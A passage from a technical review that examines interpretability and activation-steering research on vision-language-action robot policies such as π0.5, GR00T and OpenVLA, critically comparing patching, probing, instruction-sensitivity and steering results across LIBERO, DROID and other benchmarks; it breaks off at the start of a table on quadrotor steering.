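Most of this evidence is compatible with the backbone computing the location. The expert has to receive the location to move the arm there, so its activations will contain it too. Grant and colleagues overwrite layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's expert, at or after the end of the band of layers through which the location arrives. The injected activations replace whatever the expert has read from the backbone by then. The override shows that the expert's late activations are enough to determine the path, but it doesn't show where the location was first computed.

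The two accounts conflict only if "the expert holds the coordinates" means that the backbone does not. But in all three models in the patching study, text tokens in the backbone redirected the arm when swapped between runs with identical instructions, so they must have carried information about where the object was.

Grant and colleagues also edited the backbone's activations at the instruction positions. When the model received no instruction, these edits restored its choice of goal in four of five architectures. The researchers take this as evidence that the backbone holds the goal, but in later layers the same positions can also hold a location. As when only the request changes, an edit carrying "bowl" would have the same result as one carrying "where the bowl stands".

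The training data may explain part of the disagreement. In LIBERO, an object is usually in nearly the same place, so a policy could learn one path per task and need only the goal from its backbone. The 13 object pairs appear in both arrangements, so an object's name alone does not determine where to reach. π0.5 may work out a location from the image after training on varied scenes, then rely more on stored paths after fine-tuning on LIBERO.

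The expert may also help determine the target rather than receive it finished. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses attention knockout on the first frame of each trajectory and finds that visual cues shift the action tokens' activations in one direction in the early layers. In some models, language then shifts them back towards the requested task in later layers. In models that rely heavily on visual shortcuts, this correction is weak or goes in the wrong direction.

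It is also unclear how the backbone represents location. The patching study had only two possible targets, so "left" and "right" could account for every result, and the researchers note that the activations may contain a motor plan instead of explicit coordinates. Using a donor scene with the apple in a third place, where the original scene has only bare table, would help distinguish these possibilities. If the arm reached for the empty spot, the patch would have transferred a position, whereas if it went to the banana, the patch would have transferred something closer to "the other object".

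All the patches also come from the first moment of an episode, when both objects are in view and the arm is in its starting pose. Later, the gripper may hide the object, and the policy has to decide when to close the gripper and where to carry what it holds. The success of the reduced policies suggests that the same few layers can supply the information for these decisions too, but no one has yet patched them during a grasp.

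## Whether the instruction affects the action

In the patching experiments on DROID scenes, swapping one noun token redirected the arm, but the fine-tuned π0.5 that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested still went for the original fruit every time they changed the noun. Whether such policies "use" language depends partly on what "use" means. An instruction is encoded if a probe can read it from the activations. It changes the action if a different instruction, given with the same images, produces a different movement. The policy understands the instruction if the new movement is the one the new instruction asks for, which is the only sense of understanding a robot experiment can check. A policy that stalls at every unfamiliar word encodes the instruction and reacts to it, but doesn't understand it.

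### Rollouts without an instruction

Grant and colleagues ran complete LIBERO rollouts with an empty string (a null prompt) in place of the instruction. The table shows success rates in percent, with the rate for the correct instruction in brackets.

| Policy | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 5.8 (92.6) | 31.6 (91.0) | 55.0 (91.0) | 56.6 (86.4) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 12.0 (98.0) | 96.0 (100.0) | 58.0 (92.0) | – |
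| X-VLA | 10.0 (94.0) | 60.0 (100.0) | 48.0 (98.0) | 28.0 (87.6) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0 (97.0) | 70.0 (93.0) | – | 67.0 (83.0) |
| SmolVLA | – | 0.0 (89.2) | – | – |

On the goal suite, no policy got above 12%, close to the 10% that a policy would get by always performing the same task. In the other suites the image gives more of the task away, and most policies kept a good part of their success. Grant and colleagues conclude that these models rely on the instruction only when the scene leaves the goal open. (The π0.5 and SmolVLA figures come from 500 rollouts per suite, but each task always began from the same layout, so they cover only ten layouts per suite.)

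SmolVLA fits this account on one benchmark and contradicts it on another. On MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded in 82% of attempts at easy tasks without an instruction and 85% with one. On hard tasks, the rates were 41% and 62%. But the version fine-tuned on LIBERO failed in all 500 null-prompt rollouts on the object suite, where OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction. SmolVLA succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts with the real instruction but in none of 50 with a string of function words of the same length, so prompt length doesn't explain the failures. Since the two versions of SmolVLA behave so differently, the training data must matter as well as the architecture.

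A failure under a null prompt is also hard to interpret. The policy may lack information it needs, or the empty input may disrupt it because its training included no empty instructions. Naming the wrong object avoids this problem, since the instruction is still a normal sentence. Grant and colleagues tried this with X-VLA and GR00T and counted how often the robot completed the original task anyway. On the object suite, X-VLA did so in 60% to 90% of attempts and GR00T in 50%. GR00T had succeeded in 70% with no instruction, so the wrong name seems to have had some influence, although the success rates don't show whether the arm went for the named object. Grant and colleagues did not run this test on SmolVLA.

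Some of their evidence that vision dominates is weaker than it looks. They recorded activations from π0.5's backbone during rollouts with the correct instruction and injected them into rollouts with a null prompt. Success on the goal suite rose from 6% to 80%, which they take as evidence that visual context drives the action. But π0.5's image tokens attend to the instruction, so the injected activations carried information about the instruction as well as the image. The recovery may therefore show how much the instruction matters.

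### Negated instructions and swapped names

When Grant and colleagues put "do not" before the task in π0.5's instruction, the policy completed the task in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 26 of 30 with the ordinary instruction. The policy clearly doesn't respond to negation. This is unsurprising, since its demonstrations all show robots doing what the instruction says, so it had no training examples in which "do not" changed the correct action. The experiment doesn't establish whether the rest of the instruction has an effect.

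Researchers tested how nouns affect π0.5 by changing the object's name in the instruction, keeping the scene fixed and comparing where the gripper ended up. The name made no statistically significant difference on the object suite (220 rollouts), the goal suite (180) or the spatial suite (60). They conclude that π0.5 needs an object name to start the task but doesn't use it to decide where to go.

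The final position is a poor measure on the object suite because every task ends at the basket, whichever object the robot picks up. The position where the gripper first closes would be more informative. On the spatial suite, the name accounted for 17% of the variation in final position, and 60 rollouts may have been too few to confirm an effect of that size. The goal suite gives the best evidence because its tasks end in different places, yet the name accounted for under 2% of the variation.

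Even so, π0.5 normally succeeds on more than 90% of the goal suite, so the instruction as a whole must determine which movement it makes. Both results would make sense if the fine-tuned policy recognises familiar sentences but can't interpret a new combination of words. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are simple, and suggest testing longer ones that involve several objects and relations.

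They also report that a linear probe on the late layers of each model can identify the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. The detailed results support this only for π0.5's backbone, where the probe classified prompts with 99.3% accuracy. The probes listed for OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T identified the task instead, which the image may also reveal. An empty prompt is also easy to tell from a negated or ordinary one, because they differ in length and opening words. The probes show that the activations retain some information about the instruction, but not that they represent its meaning.

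### Changing one kind of word at a time

Wulff and Cangelosi made finer changes, altering the instructions for recorded moments from LIBERO's long suite in five ways and measuring how far the predictions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 departed from the original demonstration. A large departure is a good sign if "left" has been changed to "right", because a policy that understands the new instruction should act differently, but a bad sign if a word has only been replaced with a synonym.

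| Alteration | Error if the policy understands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Unchanged | Comparatively weak effect in both models |
| Broader term ("apple" becomes "fruit") | Mostly unchanged | Comparatively weak effect in both models |
| Opposite direction ("left" becomes "right") | Much larger | Largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models |
| Object absent from the scene | Larger | Weaker than verb changes in π0.5; about the same as a synonym in GR00T |
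| Empty string | No clear expectation | Strong effect in both models |

Both models responded to direction words, as they should, but their actions barely changed when the instruction named something that wasn't there. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to verbs than to nouns, and GR00T the reverse. The direction results come only from tasks whose instructions contain a suitable direction word, so part of the effect may be due to those tasks.

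Wulff and Cangelosi located these effects by patching the output of the attention step in each layer of the action module. In GR00T, the instruction had most of its effect in roughly the first ten layers, with directions standing out in layers 3, 5 and 7. The effect was larger in the layers that attend to the backbone than in the layers between them. In π0.5, the strongest effects were in the first layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12.

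They also measured how much each alteration changed the activations themselves, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method compares two sets of activations for the same inputs. In its common linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where the rows of $X$ are the activations with the original instructions, the rows of $Y$ are those with the altered ones, and both have had their averages subtracted. A score of 1 means that the inputs have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both sets.

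Reversing directions in GR00T's instructions had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but hardly changed CKA. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that "left" and "right" have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts, so swapping them moves the activations only a little, but in a direction that strongly affects the output. Another possible explanation is that CKA subtracts the average from each set of activations, so if the swap added the same vector to every activation, CKA would stay at exactly 1 however large the vector was. Measuring the plain distance between the activations would help decide between the two explanations. Either way, a stable CKA score doesn't mean that a change of wording has no effect on the robot.

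### When the shortcut fails

Most of these measurements rely on attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find. To check the estimates, Wulff and Cangelosi ran activation patching on some of the layers. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but in π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. Directions caused the worst errors. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of π0.5, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching found roughly −0.05 to −0.35. Leaving out directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251.

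An estimate based on gradients can miss a switch. Suppose the error depends on a single number $a$ in the activation,

$$\mathcal{M}(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{10a}},$$

with $a=1$ for the original instruction and $a=-1$ for the altered one. Activation patching moves $a$ from −1 to 1, and the error falls from almost 1 to almost 0. But the curve is nearly flat at $a=-1$, so attribution patching multiplies a tiny slope by the distance of 2 and estimates a fall of only 0.0009. A choice between the left and the right plate could easily work like this.

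Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold of this kind for π0.5, and add that the estimate should get worse further from the output because more nonlinear steps lie in between. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because GR00T's action module has 32 layers to π0.5's 18, and the estimates were still good in GR00T's early layers. The paper is also inconsistent about where π0.5's estimates fail, with one passage placing the largest discrepancies in the early layers and another describing good agreement there and growing underestimates later. The estimates may be worse for π0.5 because the two models receive the instruction differently, but no experiment has tested this. For now, any ranking of π0.5's layers by attribution patching needs checking with real patches.

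The signs of the activation-patching effects are also hard to interpret, and they are less reliable than the sizes. By the paper's formula, a negative value means that restoring the original activation lowers the error, as expected if the instruction helps. But the paper explains negative values in the last layers by saying that the altered instruction may have improved the prediction.

Even an exact patch measures only how one prediction changes. Removing the instruction strongly affected π0.5's predictions on the long suite, but in Grant and colleagues' rollouts without an instruction, π0.5 still succeeded on that suite 56.6% of the time.

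### From one decision to a whole journey

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied four navigation models that follow directions through a building, such as "go down the stairs and turn right". At each step, a model receives the instruction, the current camera image and some earlier ones, and chooses to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop.

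To measure sensitivity, they changed part of the input and compared the predicted path with the original one. Over a plan of $h$ actions, the score is

$$\delta=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\Big[\mathrm{MSE}(a_{t+j},\tilde{a}_{t+j})+\lambda\,\angle(\phi_{t+j},\tilde{\phi}_{t+j})\Big],$$

where $a$ is the robot's position, $\phi$ its heading, a tilde marks the path after the change, and $\lambda$ puts turns and steps on a common scale. They deleted groups of one, three or five words and checked whether the words with the largest effect belonged to the part of the instruction that a person had marked as relevant at that moment. In a separate closed-loop test, they blurred a share of the remembered images, starting with the oldest, and let the robot complete its route. All figures are percentages.

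| Model | Most influential word was relevant | Deletion had no effect | Success, no blur | Success, 50% blurred | Success, 90% blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 50.9 | 32.4 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 35.8 |
| DualVLN | 40.7 | 20.4 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| AwareVLN | 41.7 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 49.3 | 15.7 |
| NaVILA | 34.3 | 2.8 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |

NaVILA responded to almost every deletion, but often the deleted words had nothing to do with its next move. The single most influential word was relevant 34% of the time, only slightly more than the 29% across the 15 most influential words. AwareVLN did not respond to nearly half of the deletions, possibly because it could infer the missing words from the rest of the sentence. A model can therefore have low sensitivity to deletions because it understands the instruction well or because it makes little use of it.

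Makowski and colleagues also progressively replaced words with antonyms, starting at the beginning of the instruction. In CorrectNav and DualVLN, decisions late in the route stayed stable until the replacements reached later parts of the text, as expected if a model tracks which part of the instruction it is following. NaVILA's decisions changed mainly at the beginning of the route, and it seems to have relied more on its camera after that.

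A model's sensitivity to old images did not predict how much success it lost. Blurring those images clearly changed CorrectNav's next action, yet CorrectNav lost the least success of the four models. AwareVLN's next action changed less than NaVILA's, but its success fell further. The comparison is loose because it covers only four models, and Makowski and colleagues warn against comparing scores between models that plan different numbers of steps. They also did not run complete routes with altered instructions, so the mismatch has been shown only for visual memory.

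Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure the contribution to success directly. They divide a successful OpenVLA-OFT rollout into phases at the points where the robot's actions change, then repeat the task in closed loop while replacing one or more inputs during chosen phases. For language, the replacement is an empty string. Each block $b$, meaning one input during one phase, gets a Shapley value, the average difference it makes when added to every possible set $S$ of the other blocks:

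$$\phi_b=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[V(S\cup\{b\})-V(S)\big].$$

$N$ is the number of blocks and $V(S)$ is the success rate when only the blocks in $S$ keep their real input. Kim and Park approximate the average with 128 random orders.

The Shapley value is useful when one input can stand in for another. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time if it has the instruction in either half of the task, and never succeeds without it. Removing the instruction from one half changes nothing, so testing one half at a time would make the robot appear to ignore it. The Shapley value credits each half with 45 percentage points, which add up to the full 90%.

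In 25 of 30 LIBERO tasks, the most important input changed between phases. Kim and Park report that their method identified the inputs needed for success more faithfully than a comparison of immediate actions did. They also found rollouts in which later input allowed the policy to complete the task even though the arm never returned to its original path. An error measured against the demonstration would count these rollouts as failures. Each task had one fixed starting state. Replacing the instruction with an empty string tests only whether the policy needs the instruction, not whether it would follow a different one.

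### Losing the instruction in fine-tuning

Most of the policies above had been fine-tuned on narrow data. Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, studied how this affects instruction following. They fine-tuned the base version of π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of a single task, nearly always with a single instruction, and then asked it to do something slightly different in the same scene. In the resulting failure, which they call lock-in, the policy performs the trained movement regardless of the new instruction.

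They propose two remedies. The first works during training. In the usual recipe, small added matrices (LoRA) limit the changes to the backbone and action expert, but the vision encoder can change freely. Huang and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta_v-\theta_v^{\mathrm{pre}}\rVert^2$ that keeps the encoder's weights $\theta_v$ close to their values before fine-tuning. The second remedy, contrastive prompt guidance, works while the robot runs. At each denoising step, the software runs the policy once with the trained instruction and once with the new one, then exaggerates the difference:

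$$v=v_{\mathrm{old}}+w\,(v_{\mathrm{new}}-v_{\mathrm{old}}).$$

With $w=1$ this is the ordinary prediction for the new instruction. Suppose the trained instruction gives a shift of 10 units to the right, and the new one, which asks for the left cup, gives a shift of 8 units to the right. With $w=6$ the result is $10+6\,(8-10)=-2$, a shift of 2 units to the left.

The table gives successes out of 20. RETAIN is an earlier method that averages the weights of the fine-tuned and original models.

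| Trained instruction → new instruction | RETAIN, trained | RETAIN, new | Encoder penalty only, new | Guidance only, new | Both, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green mug → red or blue mug on plate | 20 | 0 | 17 | 9 | 19 |
| Blue block on green → green on blue | 17 | 6 | 18 | 7 | 19 |
| Bread → apple or carrot on plate | 20 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Lower → upper microwave | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mug on left → right plate | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
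| Right → left cup into box | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Door labelled banana → apple | 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The encoder penalty alone restored most of the ability to choose another object, but choosing another place required both remedies. Huang and colleagues show plain fine-tuning, with neither remedy, only in example rollouts, and the table has no row for it. A π0.5 trained on more data, the whole DROID dataset, succeeded 18 times out of 20 on both the block task and the food task. However, it took the left cup only 11 times out of 20 when asked for the left, and the right cup 8 times out of 20 when asked for the right, which is close to random. It never opened the correct door.

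The guidance results also show that an instruction can affect a policy's predictions without affecting the outcome. With the encoder penalty alone, the policy never picked up the left cup, so its success rate would make it look as if it ignored the word. But adding guidance brought 14 successes, and guidance can only enlarge a difference that already exists, so the predictions for "left" and "right" must have differed. Pushing away from the trained target might send the arm to the only alternative, whatever the new words were. However, the robot went back to the left plate when the instruction asked for the "write plate" instead of the "right plate", which is evidence against that explanation. Huang and colleagues report only this one nonsense instruction, and the method requires knowing the trained instruction in advance.

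Grant and colleagues disagree with Huang and colleagues about the cause. Huang and colleagues attribute it to drift in the vision encoder, partly because attention maps from the policy given ordinary fine-tuning stayed on the blue block whichever block the instruction named. Grant and colleagues reply that their probes still decode the prompt with over 99% accuracy, so the fault must lie later, in the part that generates movement. But decoding the prompt doesn't test whether the encoder can still distinguish a red mug from a green one. The training experiment is better evidence on that question, since adding the penalty to guidance raised success with a new mug from 9 to 19 and with new food from 2 to 17.

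Encoder drift explains the failures with places less well. If drift were the only problem, freezing the encoder completely should work best, but with guidance it produced only 2 successes on the microwave and 4 on the door, fewer than the penalty did. Freezing also made the trained door task harder to learn (13 successes, compared with 18), which may account for part of the gap. Drift could be tested directly by feeding the original encoder's output into the plainly fine-tuned policy and checking whether the arm then reaches for the mug it was asked to move.

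## Changing a robot's behaviour by editing its activations

Huang and colleagues corrected their fine-tuned policies at the output, by exaggerating the difference between two predictions. Steering instead edits the activations, before the policy produces an output. If an engineer wants the robot to hold a mug by its handle, they can judge an edit by how often the robot does so, but success alone doesn't show that the policy normally relies on the edited direction.

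### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

Buurmeijer and colleagues change an activation $x$ only as far as needed to bring a probe's reading within set limits. For an upper limit, the edit $u$ solves

$$\min_u\;\lVert u\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad W^{\top}(x+u)+b\le\xi_{\max}.$$

The shortest solution has the form $u=cW$, because any part of $u$ perpendicular to $W$ would make it longer without changing the reading. This solution lowers the reading $\hat{\xi}$ exactly to the limit $\xi_{\max}$, so $c=(\xi_{\max}-\hat{\xi})/\lVert W\rVert^2$.

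Suppose $W=(3,4)$, the probe's output is 0.8 and the limit is 0.5. Then $\lVert W\rVert^2=25$ and $u=-0.3\,(3,4)/25=(-0.036,-0.048)$, a vector of length 0.06. Changing only the first activation by −0.1 would also lower the output to 0.5, but that shift has length 0.1.

Adding $u$ to every token also makes the smallest total squared change that shifts the probe's input, the token average, by $u$. For example, adding 1 to each of two tokens raises their average by 1 with a total squared change of 2, while adding 2 to only one of them raises the average by the same amount with a total squared change of 4.

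Adding a fixed vector to the activations would shift every reading by the same amount, so it could leave some readings above the limit and needlessly move others already in range. The controller always brings the reading within the limits, but the arm's movement may not change to match, as happened with the height probe in OpenVLA-OFT.

Buurmeijer and colleagues first tested how the predicted actions change when multiples of $W$ are added to one layer at a time in π0 and π0-FAST, over 50 LIBERO episodes. Larger multiples produced larger average changes in all six continuous action dimensions, while the gripper's open-or-close command responded less regularly. The same multiple had less effect in later layers, perhaps because activations grow with depth, making the added vector relatively smaller.

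They then ran π0.5 in closed loop on LIBERO's spatial suite, where the robot had to lift objects by no more than 10 centimetres while carrying them, or by at least 20. The controller met both limits far more often than the unsteered policy did, and task success remained high. Rewording the instruction had no meaningful effect. Sampling up to 100 action chunks at each decision and picking the best one met either limit in fewer than 10% of rollouts. But clipping the commanded motion also worked well, with a 4-centimetre safety margin for the lower limit, so an engineer can restrict height without editing the network's activations.

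The controller is more useful for choices that are hard to express as limits on motion. The table shows the share of rollouts in which the robot made the preferred choice. The wine bottle test used 100 simulated rollouts, and the others used 50 each on DROID hardware. "Value vectors" is the neuron-clamping method of Häon and colleagues.

| Preferred choice | Unsteered | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Controller |
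|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle at the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp full coffee mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana, not metal fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass, not plastic, bowl for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

A perfect score in 50 rollouts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and Buurmeijer and colleagues stress that the method doesn't guarantee safety. They counted a rollout as successful if the robot handled the chosen object, without checking whether it then finished the task at the blender or oven. The scores also don't show whether the probe had learned a direction for "banana" or one for "left", which would work equally well if the banana and the fork stayed in the same places.

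The edits add about 1% to the time the policy needs for each prediction. Choosing among candidate chunks adds 16% with 5 candidates and 583% with 100.

### Adjusting the strength during a rollout

The minimum-norm controller responds to the probe's reading, not to the arm's measured movement. Babu and colleagues use the measured movement to adjust how strongly they clamp the ten motion neurons that had made OpenVLA fail when clamped strongly. The right strength can change during a task. In their example, a robot carrying a mug to a microwave benefits from a higher path, but a constant upward push makes it hit the top of the microwave. OpenVLA also computes each action from the current image alone, so it can't work out how fast the arm is moving, and clamping a "fast" neuron doesn't control the resulting speed.

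Their first solution is a PID controller, a standard feedback design in engineering. If $e_t$ is the target height or speed minus the measured one, the controller clamps the neurons at

$$\alpha_t=4e_t+0.5\sum_{\tau\le t}e_\tau+(e_t-e_{t-1}),$$

limited to the range from 0 to 20. The first term responds to the present error, the second builds up if the error persists, and the third helps to prevent overshooting. The target speed is 30 centimetres per second, faster than the unsteered robot ever moved. Suppose that the arm moves at a steady 10 centimetres per second, an error of 0.2 metres per second. After 20 steps the three terms are 0.8, 2 and 0, so the controller clamps the neurons at 2.8.

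The second solution is a small policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that sets each of the ten neurons separately. Babu and colleagues train one for each task, starting from the PID controller's behaviour, and reward it for height or speed as well as for completing the task. The table shows the speed tests. The LIBERO figures are averages over the four suites, and the BridgeData figures come from simulated pick-and-place tasks.

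| Control of the neurons | Speed, LIBERO (cm/s) | Success, LIBERO | Speed, BridgeData (cm/s) | Success, BridgeData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 71.4% | 16.9 | 40.0% |
| Fixed at 20 | 12.3 | 1.8% | 25.2 | 14.9% |
| PID | 14.3 | 72.5% | 18.9 | 45.8% |
| Learned | 14.2 | 76.1% | 21.4 | 48.9% |

On LIBERO, neither controller made the robot faster. The height tests had the same outcome, with an average height of 0.79 metres with or without either controller. The controllers therefore seem to have avoided the damage of strong clamping by hardly steering at all. The worked example suggests why, since 2.8 is lower than the weakest fixed setting of 5, which had also done very little. (If speed enters the formula in centimetres per second, the first term alone would exceed the limit of 20, where the robot nearly always failed. The high success rate makes it unlikely that the controller spent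 much time there.)

Steering had a clearer effect on BridgeData. The learned controller made the arm 26% faster while success rose by nearly 9 points. A fixed steering strength of 20 made the arm 49% faster but caused most attempts to fail.

The higher success rates are weak evidence about what the neurons represent. Training rewarded the learned controller for finishing the task, so it may use its ten adjustable values in ways that have little to do with speed. The controller also depends on a good starting point. When Babu and colleagues trained it from a random start, its success rate fell from 75% to 65%.

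### Steering towards successful rollouts

Other methods dispense with named concepts such as height and compare activations from successful and failed attempts at a task. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, record activations at one layer of the policy, in the action expert if it has one, during 15 rollouts per task. From the successes and the failures they compute one conceptor each, a matrix that preserves the directions along which the activations vary most and shrinks the others. With $R$ as the covariance matrix of the activations and $a$ as a setting called the aperture,

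$$C=R\,(R+a^{-2}I)^{-1}.$$

A direction with variance $\lambda$ is multiplied by $\lambda/(\lambda+a^{-2})$. With $a=1$, this factor is 0.9 for a variance of 9 and 0.1 for a variance of 1/9.

Miao and colleagues combine the two conceptors by the rule "success and not failure", where

$$\text{not }C=I-C,\qquad A\text{ and }B=(A^{-1}+B^{-1}-I)^{-1}.$$

Take a direction with factor 0.9 among the successes and 0.1 among the failures. "Not failure" turns the 0.1 into 0.9, and the combination is $1/(1/0.9+1/0.9-1)\approx0.82$. A direction with factor 0.9 in both groups ends up at about 0.10. At run time, the software replaces the activation $h$ with

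$$h'=(1-\beta)\,h+\beta\,C_{\mathrm{steer}}\,h,$$

so with $\beta=0.3$ the first direction keeps 95% of its strength and the second 73%. The method never amplifies anything. It weakens all directions, but weakens those along which the successes vary more than the failures the least. It also ignores any difference between the groups' averages, because the covariance measures only variation around the average.

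Contrastive activation addition (CAA), an older method from language models, does the opposite, adding the difference between the two averages. The table compares COAST, CAA and fine-tuning on the same 15 rollouts. The COAST results are for the version that applies the same matrix in every denoising pass. RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchens that change from episode to episode. Diffusion Policy is an imitation-learning design without a language-model backbone.

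| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | Fine-tuned | CAA | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO's long suite | 43% | 40% | 47% | 76% |
| π0.5, ten MetaWorld tasks | 69% | 53% | 79% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, ten MetaWorld tasks | 71% | 76% | 71% | 82% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | – | 36% | 45% |

A version with a separate matrix for each denoising pass reached 80% on LIBERO. On a DROID robot, COAST raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 40 percentage points across three tasks. The tasks were opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet, with 15 trials each.

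Steering produces its largest gains in simulation on partly fine-tuned policies. Miao and colleagues stopped fine-tuning these early because fully trained policies fail too rarely on LIBERO and MetaWorld to provide examples of failure. Fully fine-tuned versions of π0.5 succeed about 90% of the time on LIBERO's long suite without steering, so further training would have helped at least as much as steering did. The number of test rollouts is uncertain. Miao and colleagues report 30 per task, but all 30 success rates for steered π0.5 on LIBERO are multiples of 1/15, as expected from 15 rollouts per task.

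They also applied matrices fitted to one task to another. This tended to work better the more similar the directions along which the two tasks' failures varied (with correlations of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa), whereas similarity between the successes made no difference. They conclude that tasks share ways of failing. But some of the reported gains are impossible given the baselines in the main results. Unsteered π0.5 puts the soup and the cream cheese in the basket 80% of the time, yet they report that a matrix from another task adds 67 points, which would bring the success rate above 100%. Until this is explained, the correlations deserve little weight.

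Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, work with a fully trained π0.5 and make it fail by changing LIBERO's backgrounds or swapping objects' positions. For every layer of the action expert and every position in the action chunk, they train a linear classifier to predict failure from the activation. A failed rollout counts as failing from the moment the gripper leaves the region that successful rollouts passed through. In each layer, they then steer only the position with the most accurate classifier, and only in the last denoising pass:

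$$r'=r+s\,\alpha\,\lVert r\rVert\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad s=\pm1.$$

Here $w$ is the classifier's weight vector, and $\alpha=0.1$ makes the added vector one tenth as long as the activation $r$. The average success rate over 15 tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%.

Unlike the previous two methods, *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) determines during a rollout whether the robot needs help. It tracks a single SAE feature and records the order of its recent values, taken three at a time. For example, the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 follow the order low, high, middle, which is one of six possible orders. The software counts how often each order occurs, both among consecutive values and among every second value, and compares these frequencies with those from 24 earlier rollouts. For each task, it tracks the feature whose frequencies best separate successes from failures.

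During a new attempt, the software steers only if the feature's history has enough evidence for a comparison and looks more like the failures than the successes. It then picks the strength that should bring the history closest to the successes. On the VLABench benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 23.6% of attempts without steering and 36.1% with it. When Zhou and colleagues removed both conditions, success was 22.4%, so steering the same features without regard to timing didn't help. Adjusting the strength mattered less than timing. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, success was 69.0% without steering, 75.8% with a fixed strength at well-chosen moments, and 77.7% with an adjustable strength.

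### Comparing the three methods

All three groups tested π0.5, but on different tasks. DexJoCo is a simulated benchmark for robots with dexterous hands. Real-robot trials are counted per condition.

| | COAST | RoboIRS | SteerAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rollouts per task | 15 | Up to 20 | 24 |
| Where the edit applies | One layer of the action expert | One action token in each expert layer | One SAE feature in the encoder branch |
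| Success in simulation | LIBERO 43% → 76%, RoboCasa 40% → 55% | Altered LIBERO 44.4% → 66.2% | RoboTwin 69.0% → 77.7%, DexJoCo 62.3% → 71.9% |
| Simulated tasks that got worse | 0 of 27 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 18 |
| Success on real robots | Up 40 points (45 trials) | 18% → 38% (100 trials) | 31.1% → 52.2% (90 trials) |

These methods need more data than the labelled rollouts alone. Lei and colleagues test five strengths per task, apparently with 20 rollouts each, and sometimes repeat the search with the opposite sign, which adds 100 to 200 rollouts per task. COAST requires choosing a layer, aperture and strength, although Miao and colleagues propose a shortcut that recovers 93% of the full search's performance with 3% to 8% of the settings. SteerAct needs an SAE trained in advance, but all tasks share the same one.

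The baselines are the bigger obstacle to a fair comparison, because the methods do worse when other researchers run them. When Zhou and colleagues ran COAST with π0.5, success hardly changed on RoboTwin (68.4%, compared with 69.0% unsteered), rose by 3 points on DexJoCo and fell by 10 points on the real robot. Success fell on seven of the 18 simulated tasks. Zhou and colleagues used the variant that relies on successes alone, which had reached only 63% on LIBERO in Miao and colleagues' own tests.

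Such choices can greatly change how much CAA helps. It added 4 points on LIBERO when Miao and colleagues ran it, but 18 points when Lei and colleagues applied it to the tokens their classifiers had picked. RoboIRS therefore outperformed this simpler method by less than 4 points on average, and did worse on 5 of the 15 tasks. Generating 16 candidate chunks and choosing one with a classifier reached 58.6%, but took about eight times as much computing time.

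The groups also disagree about where to intervene. Miao and colleagues argue that the action expert is the bottleneck because it does not fully use what the backbone provides. Zhou and colleagues tried their method in both the encoder branch and the action expert. Success rates were higher in the encoder branch, at 77.7% versus 70.9% on RoboTwin and 52.2% versus 33.3% on the real robot. RoboIRS achieved its gains by editing the expert, so a poor result there may reflect the type of edit more than the location.

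### Steering a team of quadrotors

The methods described so far keep the robot on its original task. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses activation edits to add new tasks. The base policy flies eight simulated quadrotors to separate goals without collisions. Each robot runs its own copy of the policy, which combines information about the robot, its neighbours and nearby obstacles into an activation of only 30 numbers.

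They train an SAE on this activation and select the features that correlate most with measures such as velocity or the shape of a formation. A second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, then edits the selected features at every step. It replaces each feature value $f_j$ with

$$f_j'=m_j f_j+c_j,$$

where $m_j$ lies between 0.5 and 10 and $c_j$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The rest of the frozen base policy converts the edited activation into thrusts for the four rotors. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated environments. Exposure counts how often a surveillance camera sees a robot.

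| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Unsteered | Steered | Collision-free, unsteered | Collision-free, steered |
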